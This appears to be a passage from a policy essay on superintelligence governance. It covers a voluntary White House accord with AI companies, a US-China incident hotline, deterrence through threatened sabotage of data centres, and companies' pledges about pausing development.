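On the day he vowed never to stifle AI, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its terms don't limit how fast the companies may develop AI, but they have some use for pacing, because a company that has let auditors in would find it harder to break a later promise to slow down.

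A few days earlier, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States had announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, along with a regular dialogue. Axios reported in September that the two countries were due to hold their next exchange by November. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his November essay.

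A hotline falls far short of a treaty, but it addresses one route to war that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which a government misreads an accident or a cyberattack during a crisis. It also gives officials a reason to agree on what counts as a serious incident, which they would need to do before writing rules to prevent one. Rendall and colleagues think another important first step would be to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They believe joint safety research might succeed even if every attempt to restrict AI failed, because it would make whoever deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

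More ambitious proposals would have an international agency regulate superintelligence, or put all advanced research in a single international project. These resemble the failed American plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles. But the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while they were still rivals and distrusted each other, so the failure of a first plan doesn't rule out a narrower agreement.

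### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seeking domination through AI. Under this plan, a state that tried could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. States would then have little to gain by racing.

One advantage of deterrence over an agreement is that neither side has to trust the other or sign anything. A government that refuses to negotiate may still hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rival will destroy. But the threat works only if the rival can see the project coming, can stop it and would do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt the last two conditions, for much the same reasons that they doubt a preventive war would happen. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar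 Delaney's article "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

Deterrence by threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their data centres, spread them out and move them underground, whereas a treaty requires states to open them to inspectors. Deterrence therefore makes it harder for states to see what their rivals are doing, even though it only works if they can. It also needs a clear limit on AI development, and governments have no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence. If states disagree about whether a rival has passed the limit, an attack could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

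Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one. Any treaty needs some penalty for cheating, and most penalties, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips, carry much less risk of war than sabotage does.

### If there is no agreement

Supporters of a democratic lead would try to stay ahead while using some of the lead to work on safety. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills to restrict China's access to chips and thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But without an agreement, America could slow down only for as long as it stayed ahead of Chinese projects. If making AI safe took five years and the lead was one, Amodei would have to choose between his belief that authoritarian states must not be first and his promise that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

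OpenAI has promised never to build superintelligence if that means giving up human control, and it says every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. As stated, the promise doesn't depend on what anyone else does, which is hard to reconcile with the clause about rivals in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse to build superintelligence even if everyone else went ahead, and would keep pressing governments for a halt. They think a careful company that joins the race adds to the danger and cannot reduce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open.

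A careful country could still give its safety research away, as Rendall and colleagues advise. They see this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because one careful developer that works out how to align AI can solve the problem for everyone if the others adopt its method.

A careful company could also publicly offer to stop training more powerful models for a fixed period if named competitors do the same and let inspectors confirm it. If they refused, the company would have lost nothing, and the public would know who had refused. The offer would answer Carlsmith's objection that some developers will race whatever Anthropic does, because the company would stop only if they did. It would also define in advance what would count as a change of course by its rivals. The company would first need the government's assurance that the offer was legal.
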